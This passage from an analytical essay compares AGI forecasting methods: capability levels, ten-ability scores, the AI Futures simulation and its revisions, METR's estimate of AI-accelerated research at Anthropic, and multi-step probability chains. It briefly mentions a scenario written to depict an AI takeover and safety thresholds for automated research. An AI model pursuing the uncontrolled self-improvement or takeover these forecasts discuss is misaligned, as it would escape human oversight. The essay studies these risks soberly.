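A defender of OpenAI's scale could reply that solving a famous problem isn't innovating, because somebody else posed the question. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, makes a similar distinction in an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*. He said he had always used the ability of AI systems to "invent their own hypotheses" as a benchmark for AGI, and he thought this ability was clearly missing. METR's November results support the defender's reply, since its staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful.

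Another possible reply is that a level begins only when AI can do that kind of work reliably in most fields, so one success in mathematics doesn't count. This is reasonable and would preserve the order of the levels, but it makes the scale less useful for forecasting, because nobody can tell from a success in mathematics how long innovation in other fields will take.

Reasoners arriving before agents is only weak evidence for the scale, because OpenAI was already close to level 2 when it wrote the list. Even level 3 is ambiguous. OpenAI describes an AI that spends several days working, while METR measures how long the same work would take a person. An AI that does a week of human work in an afternoon would pass a test based on METR's measure, but it may never have worked for several days.

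Levels 3 and 4 both seem to be arriving in pieces, with some kinds of independent work and some kinds of innovation well ahead of others, so the 2026 evidence doesn't show that level 4 arrived first. Mineault (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, suggests that progress is uneven because AI is unreliable at abilities that its training data captures poorly. If so, the order in which AI gains abilities depends partly on what people happen to have recorded, and a list ordered by what people find difficult will often be wrong.

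### Scores for ten abilities

One response to uneven abilities is to measure each one separately. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its cognitive skills. It takes its list of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on cognitive tests. Each ability makes up 10% of a system's score, and a score of 100% counts as AGI.

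| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Both models are Emerging AGI on DeepMind's scale, but the profile shows that a great deal changed between them. It also shows that neither could store new long-term memories. Neither could reliably remember an address from earlier in the day, for example, or keep applying a formatting rule that a colleague explained on Monday.

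*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of several definitions of AGI, credits the method with fixing its ten abilities in advance, so that nobody can drop the ones AI is bad at. But it notes that the definition doesn't specify whether an AI may wait for a person to prompt it. An AI that could do every task, but only when asked, might score 100% and still be useless as an agent.

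The total leaves out much of what the profile shows. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objected to the equal weights, asking whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent, whatever its other scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) questions the averaging. Doubling the weight of memory storage to 20% and reducing the others proportionally would lower GPT-5's total from 57% to 51%. Multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root, another standard kind of average, would lower it to zero. *A Definition of AGI* warns that an AI with a total of 90% could still have crippling amnesia, and recommends publishing the whole profile.

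A system's strength in one area can also hide a weakness in another. Developers often make up for missing long-term memory by putting an entire codebase or conversation into the model's working memory. That helps for a few hours, but it is expensive and fails when a job takes weeks.

### Why 57% is not 57% of the way there

The score rose 30 points in the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. If it kept rising at that rate, which it may not, it would reach 95% in about September 2028.

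GPT-5 was 43 points short of 100%, and 23 of those points were in storing memories, retrieving them and speed, where it scored the same as GPT-4. Extending each ability's trend would therefore give no date for reaching 95%. A single discovery about memory could add ten points in a month, or those ten points could take longer to gain than all the others combined.

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, took a better approach by asking what kind of advance each gap needs. They thought ordinary engineering would probably fix most of them. For example, GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions in one test of factual recall, but Anthropic's models gave far fewer, which suggests the problem is solvable. But they expected long-term memory to need a breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models of 2024.

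Khoja, who also worked on *A Definition of AGI*, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. His median is close to the simple extrapolation, but it comes from his judgement of how hard memory is, which the score doesn't measure.

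This forecast also conflicts much less with LEAP's median of 2050 than it appears to, because *A Definition of AGI* covers the general abilities of an educated adult and leaves out specialised professional skills. It also explicitly doesn't try to predict automation.

Official scores for 2026 models would help to test Khoja's forecast, but in August the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) also used the original scores. Todd expected GPT-5.4, with software that lets it act as an agent, to do better than 57%, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%. He also guessed that 100% wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to test.

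### DeepMind and OpenAI since 2024

DeepMind has also moved towards profiles. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2023 levels as a first step that left unclear how to judge the gap between AI and human abilities. Its framework, published in March, also has ten parts, but not the same ten. It includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (an AI's knowledge and control of its own thinking), and has no separate category for speed.

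Burnell and colleagues propose giving AI systems and people the same unpublished tests under the same conditions, then calculating what share of the people each system beats on each of ten abilities. A system that scores below the human median on even one ability would probably struggle with some real-world work.

The comparison group has also changed. Morris and colleagues compared AI with adults skilled at each task, while Burnell and colleagues compare it with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. An AI that reasons better than 60% of those adults may still reason worse than most engineers, so reaching the 50th percentile in the new framework is a lower bar than reaching Competent in the old one.

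Researchers can't yet use the framework to rate AI systems, because good tests don't exist for several of the abilities, including learning and attention. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public contest to create such tests. Researchers also haven't yet shown that a low score on one ability predicts failure at particular kinds of work.

OpenAI's more recent plans include a date. Altman and Pachocki (2026) set them out in June in *Built for broad benefit*. According to TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, one of the three aims is to build an automated AI researcher, and OpenAI expects AI to be doing a significant part of its research by March 2028. "Significant" is vague, but outsiders can at least check after that date whether the forecast came true.

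### Vocabulary and triggers

Levels help clarify what a forecast is about. Morris and colleagues think that many earlier definitions of AGI correspond to Competent AGI, while OpenAI's charter, which requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, is closer to Exceptional. Two people who both predict "AGI by 2030" may therefore mean systems two levels apart. LEAP's definition is roughly Expert AGI with a specified pass mark of 90% of tasks. It also includes conditions about cost and availability that DeepMind's fourth principle would exclude.

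Levels can also trigger safety measures. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, assigns AI systems to safety levels according to their dangerous capabilities and specifies the precautions for each. The levels are modeled on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A company can follow such a rule without predicting when the next level will arrive, as long as it has a test that detects the capability in time.

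Sarma and colleagues recommend similar triggers for governments. If AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research, they think planners should revisit any assumption that AGI is far away.

All of these triggers depend on particular abilities, which is sensible because AI systems' abilities are so uneven. Morris and colleagues expect mass job losses to become a risk around Expert AGI and the most extreme dangers at the two levels above it. But they warn that an AI might learn a great deal of chemical engineering before it learns much ethical reasoning. Such a system could still be rated Emerging overall, so a safety rule tied to its overall level would not take effect.

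## Models that simulate AI development stage by stage

Stage simulations calculate the time between milestones from the causes of progress, mainly chips, researchers and AI's contribution to AI research. The best-known ones come from the AI Futures Project, which published its first simulation with the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025 and replaced it with the AI Futures Model that December.

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI goes from automating all of its coding to superintelligence within a year. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that people often talked about an AI takeover without working out what it would look like, so his group wanted to write a scenario that showed this. A scenario needs only one plausible sequence of events, while the models estimate when those events would happen and how much the dates could vary.

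### How the AI Futures Model works

The model follows the leading AI company. Its inputs are forecasts of how many chips and researchers the company will have, plus estimates of how good AI already is at coding and research. In plain form, it repeats three calculations as simulated time passes:

- research effort = experiments completed × value of each experiment
- growth in software efficiency = research effort ÷ difficulty of finding new ideas
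- effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

More effective compute makes AI more capable, and more capable AI completes more experiments and chooses better ones, so the results of the third calculation feed back into the first. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which weakens this feedback.

The loop passes five milestones, which the AI Futures Project defines as follows.

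| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Replace the company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researcher, and so do all of the company's AI research |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Beat the company's best researcher by twice the gap between its best and median researchers |
| TED-AI | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
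| Superintelligence | Beat the best people by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Stage 1 ends with the automated coder (AC). The original version of the model extends METR's time-horizon trend to a length that the forecaster equates with full automation of coding. It then adjusts the straight-line trend because growth in chips and staff may slow, AI may speed up the research, and each doubling of the horizon may be easier than the last.

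Stage 2 runs from the AC to the SAR. Once AI writes all the code, the company can set up experiments much faster, but it still needs chips to run them on. If labour and chips matter equally, so that the number of experiments grows with the square root of each, a hundredfold increase in coding labour alone gives only ten times as many experiments. The company then needs better experiments, which depend on "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Stage 2 is short if AI already has good taste when it masters coding, or if its taste improves quickly.

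In stage 3 the AI does all the research and improves itself. If its research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even without extra chips. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. With the new model's median settings, each would take 1.2 times as long as the one before if taste were the only thing improving. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take 17 months at a ratio of 0.7 and 45 months at 1.2.

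The new model also includes growth in chips, so progress after the SAR can be fast even when taste alone wouldn't sustain it. Some simulations go from a SAR to superintelligence in months. In others the feedback dies out, and superintelligence comes only once more computing power is available.

Nobody knows the right settings, so the forecasters give each one a range, and the model runs many times with values drawn at random from those ranges. The resulting spread of dates is the model's forecast, which each forecaster then adjusts by judgement. In December 2025, the model's median for the AC using Lifland's ranges was late 2030. He moved it to mid-2032, mostly to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

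### Why the new model gave later dates

The *AI 2027* model forecast a slightly more demanding milestone, the superhuman coder, which is an AI that would help a company as much as if each of its coders matched its best one, worked 30 times as fast, and had 30 copies added. With median settings and a time horizon that grows faster than exponentially, the old model dated this milestone to January 2027. The new model gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

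| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| New estimates for other settings, mainly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the company's chips and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need chips as well as labour | 1 year |

The largest delay came partly from correcting mistakes. The old model contained an unintended assumption that ideas never get harder to find. Under that assumption, if AI doubled researchers' productivity and then stopped improving, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. In the new model, growth jumps and then slows as the easy ideas run out. A bug in the old code also exaggerated how much AI would help in the years before the superhuman coder.

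The forum writer titotal had criticized the old model in June 2025, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One main target was the option in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the next doubling takes four months, all the remaining doublings together take 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then whether it is a second or a week today. titotal argued that neither theory nor data justified such a curve, and that the model's estimates of how much AI helps with research were also faulty.

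Lifland accepted some of the technical criticisms but defended the overall approach. The AI Futures Project's argument that horizons must eventually become infinite is a good reason to expect an upward bend, but it doesn't show whether the bend has started. The group also argues that a model, unlike intuition, sets out its reasoning for others to criticize, and the critique is a fair example of that benefit.

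The group says fixing the model changed its forecasts more than new evidence about AI did. If a few modelling decisions can move the date by five years, the true uncertainty is wider than any one version's range of dates. Lifland seems to have allowed for this early on, since he forecast the superhuman coder for 2030 when the old model gave December 2028.

### Revisions in April and August 2026

The dates began to move earlier again within months. By April, METR had revised its time-horizon tasks and measured several new models, and the results showed faster growth than before. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. AI Futures also gave some weight to how quickly people were adopting coding agents. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release.

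| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for the AC | Lifland's median for the AC |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In August the group stopped relying on time horizons alone. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an AC, and Kwa had found for METR that the assumption about faster-than-exponential growth could alone move the date by about twenty years. With Kokotajlo's December settings, switching to an exponential trend delayed the predicted AC by five years.

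The group's preferred replacement is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the quantity to extrapolate is the uplift minus 1. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives a simple version with Kokotajlo's median estimates. Uplift in August was 2, (uplift − 1) was doubling every five months, and an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. The quantity therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

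log₂(19 / 1) = 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months = 21 months

That gives May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time has these effects:

| Estimate changed | Doublings needed | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is now 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Uplift is now 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| An AC needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |

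All five dates fall within 20 months of one another, a much narrower spread than Kwa found with time horizons. But all five depend on the trend staying exponential, and the evidence for its starting point and speed is poor. A METR trial found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part and risk having to work without it. Anthropic's staff, however, reported an average uplift of 4 in April.

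Kokotajlo's doubling time also draws on those staff surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. (Uplift − 1) therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. He used five months, partly because one of the models in the surveys was unusually good for its date and partly because other researchers thought growth was slower. He points out that the growth rate should still be roughly right if staff always exaggerate by about the same amount, but that requires comparable surveys, and these two weren't. The 1.25 was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the 4 was a geometric mean from a later survey. METR (2026), reviewing an Anthropic risk report in May, found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its framing of the questions and people's difficulty in judging their own speed-up.

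The full model gives Kokotajlo a date for AC earlier than May 2028, because it includes AI's growing help with research. It can also use revenue instead of uplift. Leading companies' revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, and the forecasters guessed how much revenue a company with an AC would have. The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident.

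The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because each method needs a guess about the level that corresponds to an AC, and all three then use the same model of how AI research works. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their estimates, but the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing beliefs, and Lifland did see results from the simple uplift model before setting his. The forecasters also still disagreed after using the methods. Kokotajlo's 10–90% range for the AC ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070.

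### METR's study of Anthropic

The November revision drew on a different kind of evidence. On 5 November METR published its assessment of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

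METR's main public measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on it between March 2024 and October 2025. After that they gained about 29 a year, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR estimates the new pace at 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the change, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Overall, METR judges that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were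 1.3 or 3.

Unreleased models show that the acceleration is more than a single jump at Claude Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see that jump and otherwise no change in pace. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5. Ryan Greenblatt, whose private estimates the AI Futures Project had used in August, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

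The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its size. METR is confident that it didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors contributed more in late 2025. But METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

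Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic's stated aim was to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people who saw all of it remained unsure. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the central finding significant and stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic also removed details supporting that conclusion.

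### What doubling the pace requires

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons. (Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the study.)

1. Progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms. If growth in training compute stays the same, algorithms have to do all the extra work. With compute growing 2.6-fold a year and efficiency fivefold, as in Kwa's model, doubling the overall pace means improving algorithms about 2.6 times as fast.
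2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips stays on trend, labour has to increase by the square of 2.6, or nearly sevenfold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra's rough estimate is a tenfold speed-up.

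Cotra describes a tenfold speed-up as giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes in the outside world, which is much better than hiring nine more people per researcher. Anthropic's staff had reported a speed-up of about twelvefold in informal polls, surprisingly close to the calculated figure.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks both numbers are far too high. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier post, then worked out that a company with a sevenfold speed-up would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of the chips it uses for experiments, than give up its best AI. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either comparison.

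OpenAI has asked its researchers almost exactly that question, and the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that, on the same assumptions, these answers imply a speed-up factor of only about 1.3. The comparison is imperfect because it leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 was already giving and because the answers come from OpenAI rather than Anthropic. But a question about what people would give up seems harder to answer carelessly than one about how many times faster they feel.

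Tadepalli attributes the missing speed-up to experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute that researchers use to test ideas. A model by Greenblatt implies that if this experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any more help from AI. Anthropic would also have had good reason to increase it faster, since more productive researchers can make better use of more chips. The second step of Cotra's argument assumes that Anthropic's experiment compute did not grow faster than usual.

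This objection seems strong to me only about how to divide the credit. Extra experiments would still make AI improve faster, whatever their cause. But a company can't keep increasing its experiment budget faster than the trend for long, whereas help from AI might compound.

### From one company's speed-up to a date

The AI Futures Project needed to isolate AI's contribution to the acceleration. A pace of 1.9 times normal is an increase of 0.9, and AI accounts for 80% of that, or about 0.7, so AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as normal. Lifland and colleagues put this speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

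They then dated the SAR in several ways.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
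| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The last method discards every simulation that doesn't match METR's estimate. The model had assigned such a speed-up a very low probability, so the remaining simulations use extreme settings. In the median remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher by September 2026. The date is later if the simulations must also show a speed-up of 1.2 in May, which fits a more gradual rise.

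A result that a model gave less than a 4% chance is also a reason to doubt the model, the estimate, or both. Lifland and colleagues looked for flaws in the model but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would overturn the result.

The methods agree on roughly 2027, but most of them depend on data from one company, and METR's estimate affects several of them. Including other developers' models gives an acceleration of 1.4. If that were the true figure and AI still accounted for 80% of it, the AI-driven speed-up would be about 1.3 instead of 1.7. That is close to what Greenblatt had expected before the study, so it would give little reason to move the date.

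Tadepalli also objects to the next step, from the SAR to TED-AI. People who expect AGI to take decades often accept that AI will automate AI research, but think progress elsewhere will depend on things like collecting data in other fields. METR's study doesn't bear on that disagreement. The AI Futures Model assumes an answer by converting skill at AI research into general ability, a conversion it calls very rough. The 35–65% chance given for TED-AI before 2028 therefore deserves less confidence than the date given for the SAR.

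### A model with eight parameters

Kwa built his simpler model in February 2026, partly because the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and he found it hard to understand. METR's version has eight. It leaves out time horizons and research taste, and it predicts the share of AI research that AI can do. Two equations do most of the work:

*S*′ = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1 − *β*)

*f* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*v*(log(*CS*) − log *E*)))

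In the first equation, *S* is software efficiency and *S*′ is how fast it rises. *L* is human labour, *C* is computing power and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so if AI can do 90% of all the tasks, human labour goes ten times as far. The exponents *α* and *ζ* set how much labour and computing power matter, and *β* sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the second equation, *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly further gains in effective compute automate the rest.

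A calculation with mid-range inputs shows roughly where Kwa's date comes from. Suppose AI could do 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026, and going from 50% to 73% takes a 17-fold increase in effective compute. Going from 37.5% to 99% would then take about a two-million-fold increase. If effective compute kept growing at its starting rate of 13-fold a year, AI would reach 99% in 5.7 years, in September 2031. Kwa's median is 2032 because growth in software efficiency slows somewhat in most of his simulations.

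Kwa also makes the deliberately cautious assumption that automating one task can't make up for a shortage of work on another. The forecast date for 99% automation is fairly stable. It is around 2034 even if *β* is 0.9, near the top of its range. It would fall after 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% automation also took more than a 37-fold increase.

Cotra's calculation gave labour and chips equal importance, which corresponds to an *α* of 0.5 in the simpler model, but Kwa's values don't go above 0.35. At 0.35, improving algorithms 2.6 times as fast would take 15 times as much labour instead of seven, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Either labour matters more than Kwa assumed, or AI has helped more than even Anthropic's staff say, or something else, such as extra chips for experiments, explains part of the speedup.

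### Bottlenecks and milestones

Halstead adjusted the August forecast to account for factors the simulation leaves out. He worried that AI's poor judgement and unreliable alignment could hold back automation even as its technical skill improved. He also suspected that real research has more sequential steps than the model includes, so in a quarter of his simulations he set a six-month minimum on the period from the AC to TED-AI. But the model also leaves out AI designing and manufacturing better chips, which would speed up progress after the AC. Overall, he cut the model's 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 to 60%.

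Earlier versions of the model lacked some bottlenecks that had gone unnoticed. Until August, software improvements in the simulation took effect without the company having to train a new AI. Adding the training run lowered the model's probability of very fast progress after the AC.

The milestones are also difficult to observe. The AC and the SAR both depend on a choice that a company may never face, since it can use AI and keep its human staff. The trade-off questions in OpenAI's survey come closest to measuring this choice, but giving up 40% of a team's headcount is still far from preferring AI to a team of the world's best researchers.

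Even a written threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic's safety policy includes one for AI that doubles the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. In a November filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, but Cotra interpreted METR's report to mean that it already had.

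## Multiplying the odds and adding the lengths of successive steps

A forecaster can turn a chain of steps into a forecast without a simulation, either by multiplying the steps' probabilities to get the chance of AGI by some deadline or by adding up their lengths to get a date. Both calculations are easy to get wrong. Careless multiplying tends to make AGI look too unlikely, while careless adding tends to make it look too close.

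### Ten steps to 2043

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance at 0.4%. Open Philanthropy defined the target roughly as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Because that includes physical work, the target is close to HLMI. AI researchers surveyed the same year gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047.

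| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| Someone finds a way for AGIs to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 per hour of equivalent human work | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail development | 70% |
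| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by warning people to slow down | 90% |
| War doesn't derail development | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The first five figures multiply to 1.1% and the last five to 38%, and the product of those two is about 0.4%. "Derail" here means delaying AGI past 2043, so the 70% for war includes cases where a war happens but doesn't delay AGI that long.

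Allyn-Feuer and Sanders stress that their criteria are demanding. A superhuman AGI that cost too much to replace ordinary workers wouldn't meet them, nor would a cheap one with large gaps in its abilities. Their forecast is therefore compatible with AI that would meet many other forecasters' criteria.

The lowest figure, 16% for cost, rests on an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, though they allow for an AGI needing far more or far less. Carlsmith, whose work Cotra used, thought 10¹⁵ was probably enough. Self-driving cars offer a rough check. If driving takes 1% of the brain, the higher estimate implies that a car needs at least 10¹⁸ operations a second, but the self-driving cars of 2023 managed with about 10¹⁴. (They also needed far more practice than a person does, and coped badly with unfamiliar places, so the comparison flatters them.)

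Yet even if low cost were certain, the product would rise only to 2.5%. It is small mainly because there are ten steps and most are far from certain.

Events since 2023 have tested some of the steps but settled none. Progress has been most visible in algorithms. By November 2026 AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem and could finish some tasks that take a person a week. AI also learns quickly when a computer can score its attempts, but that is weak evidence about skills that need slow or risky practice, such as teaching children to swim. GPT-4 could already write text for far less than $25 an hour in 2023, but the cost step covers nearly all work, and the cost of using AI for work it can't do yet is unknown.

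There has been less progress on the physical steps, judging by the two-minute time horizon for making coffee. Computing power has grown quickly, but whether it will be enough depends on how much an AGI needs.

No war, pandemic, depression or law has stopped AI development so far, but this is weak evidence that none will, because only three and a half of the twenty years have passed. If the risk is the same every year, getting this far raises the chance of avoiding all five derailments from 38% to 45%.

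### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2016 Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for a mistake that is easy to make in arguments of this form. His example was Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. The wiki entry *Multiple stage fallacy* calculates that this implies roughly 80% for one stage and 90% for the other, which might have sounded overconfident without the market price.

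Yudkowsky blames several habits for multi-stage estimates that come out too low. People judge a later stage by the world as it is today, when they should assume that every earlier stage has succeeded. They treat a stage as required when the outcome could be reached without it. They also avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so each extra stage lowers the product too much. If the right probability for each of ten stages is 95%, the product is about 60%, but a forecaster who cautiously gives each stage 80% gets about 11%. A sceptic can lower the answer further by thinking of more stages.

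The blogger Jeff Kaufman is not convinced that this is a fallacy. Yudkowsky's harshest example was Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that his figures were conditional, that no alternative route seemed nearly as likely, and that more examples were needed to show that the method misleads people. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he points out that businesses use the same arithmetic, with decent results, to predict how many website visitors will become customers. This is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but businesses can measure each step on thousands of visitors, and AGI forecasters have no comparable set of attempts to measure.

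The arithmetic itself is correct for any three events:

*P*(A and B and C) = *P*(A) × *P*(B given A) × *P*(C given A and B)

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew of the objection and say that their figures are conditional in this sense. Their 46% for chips and electricity, for example, assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, and they would have given a much lower figure otherwise. Their method also doesn't always produce a tiny answer, since it gives 41% for 2100. Reaching 41% over ten steps requires a geometric mean of about 91% a step, compared with 58% in the forecast for 2043.

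### How much dependence matters

Suppose AGI requires ten steps, each with a 60% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%.

Now suppose the forecaster doesn't know whether AGI is easy or hard to build. In an easy world each step has a 90% chance, in a hard world each has 30%, and the two worlds are equally likely. Each step considered alone still has a 60% chance. But the chance of all ten is

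(0.9¹⁰ + 0.3¹⁰) / 2 = (0.3487 + 0.000006) / 2 ≈ 17%

That is almost thirty times higher, because the steps now tend to succeed or fail together. Each success is evidence that the world is easy, so the next step is more likely to succeed.

| Steps already completed | Chance that the world is easy | Chance of the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 90% | 84% |
| 3 | 96% | 88% |
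| 9 | Over 99.9% | 90% |

Multiplying the figures for all ten steps gives the same 17%. A forecaster who assigns 60% to each of the ten steps ignores the evidence that success at earlier steps would provide about later ones.

The conditional probabilities in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* don't climb like this. The first five are 60%, 40%, 16%, 60% and 46%. That alone isn't evidence of a mistake, since some steps may be harder than others. But the first three together have a probability of only 3.8%, so the fourth assumes a world where something very unlikely has already happened. In that world, AI learns faster than people and works for less than $25 an hour. The most likely explanation is that AI progressed far faster than expected, in which case 60% for good robots and 46% for enough chips look low.

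A partial answer is that the steps are in logical order, which needn't be the order in which they happen. If an AGI needs a vast number of chips, someone has to make them before it exists, so only its weaker predecessors can help make them. Success can also come too late to be much use, since algorithms invented in 2038 would leave just five years for everything else.

The answer works less well for war. The 30% chance of derailment by war is largely about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. But by that point in the chain, chip production has already grown massively, and more of it would probably be outside Taiwan. The estimate seems to be based on the chip industry as it was in 2023.

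### Routes that a chain leaves out

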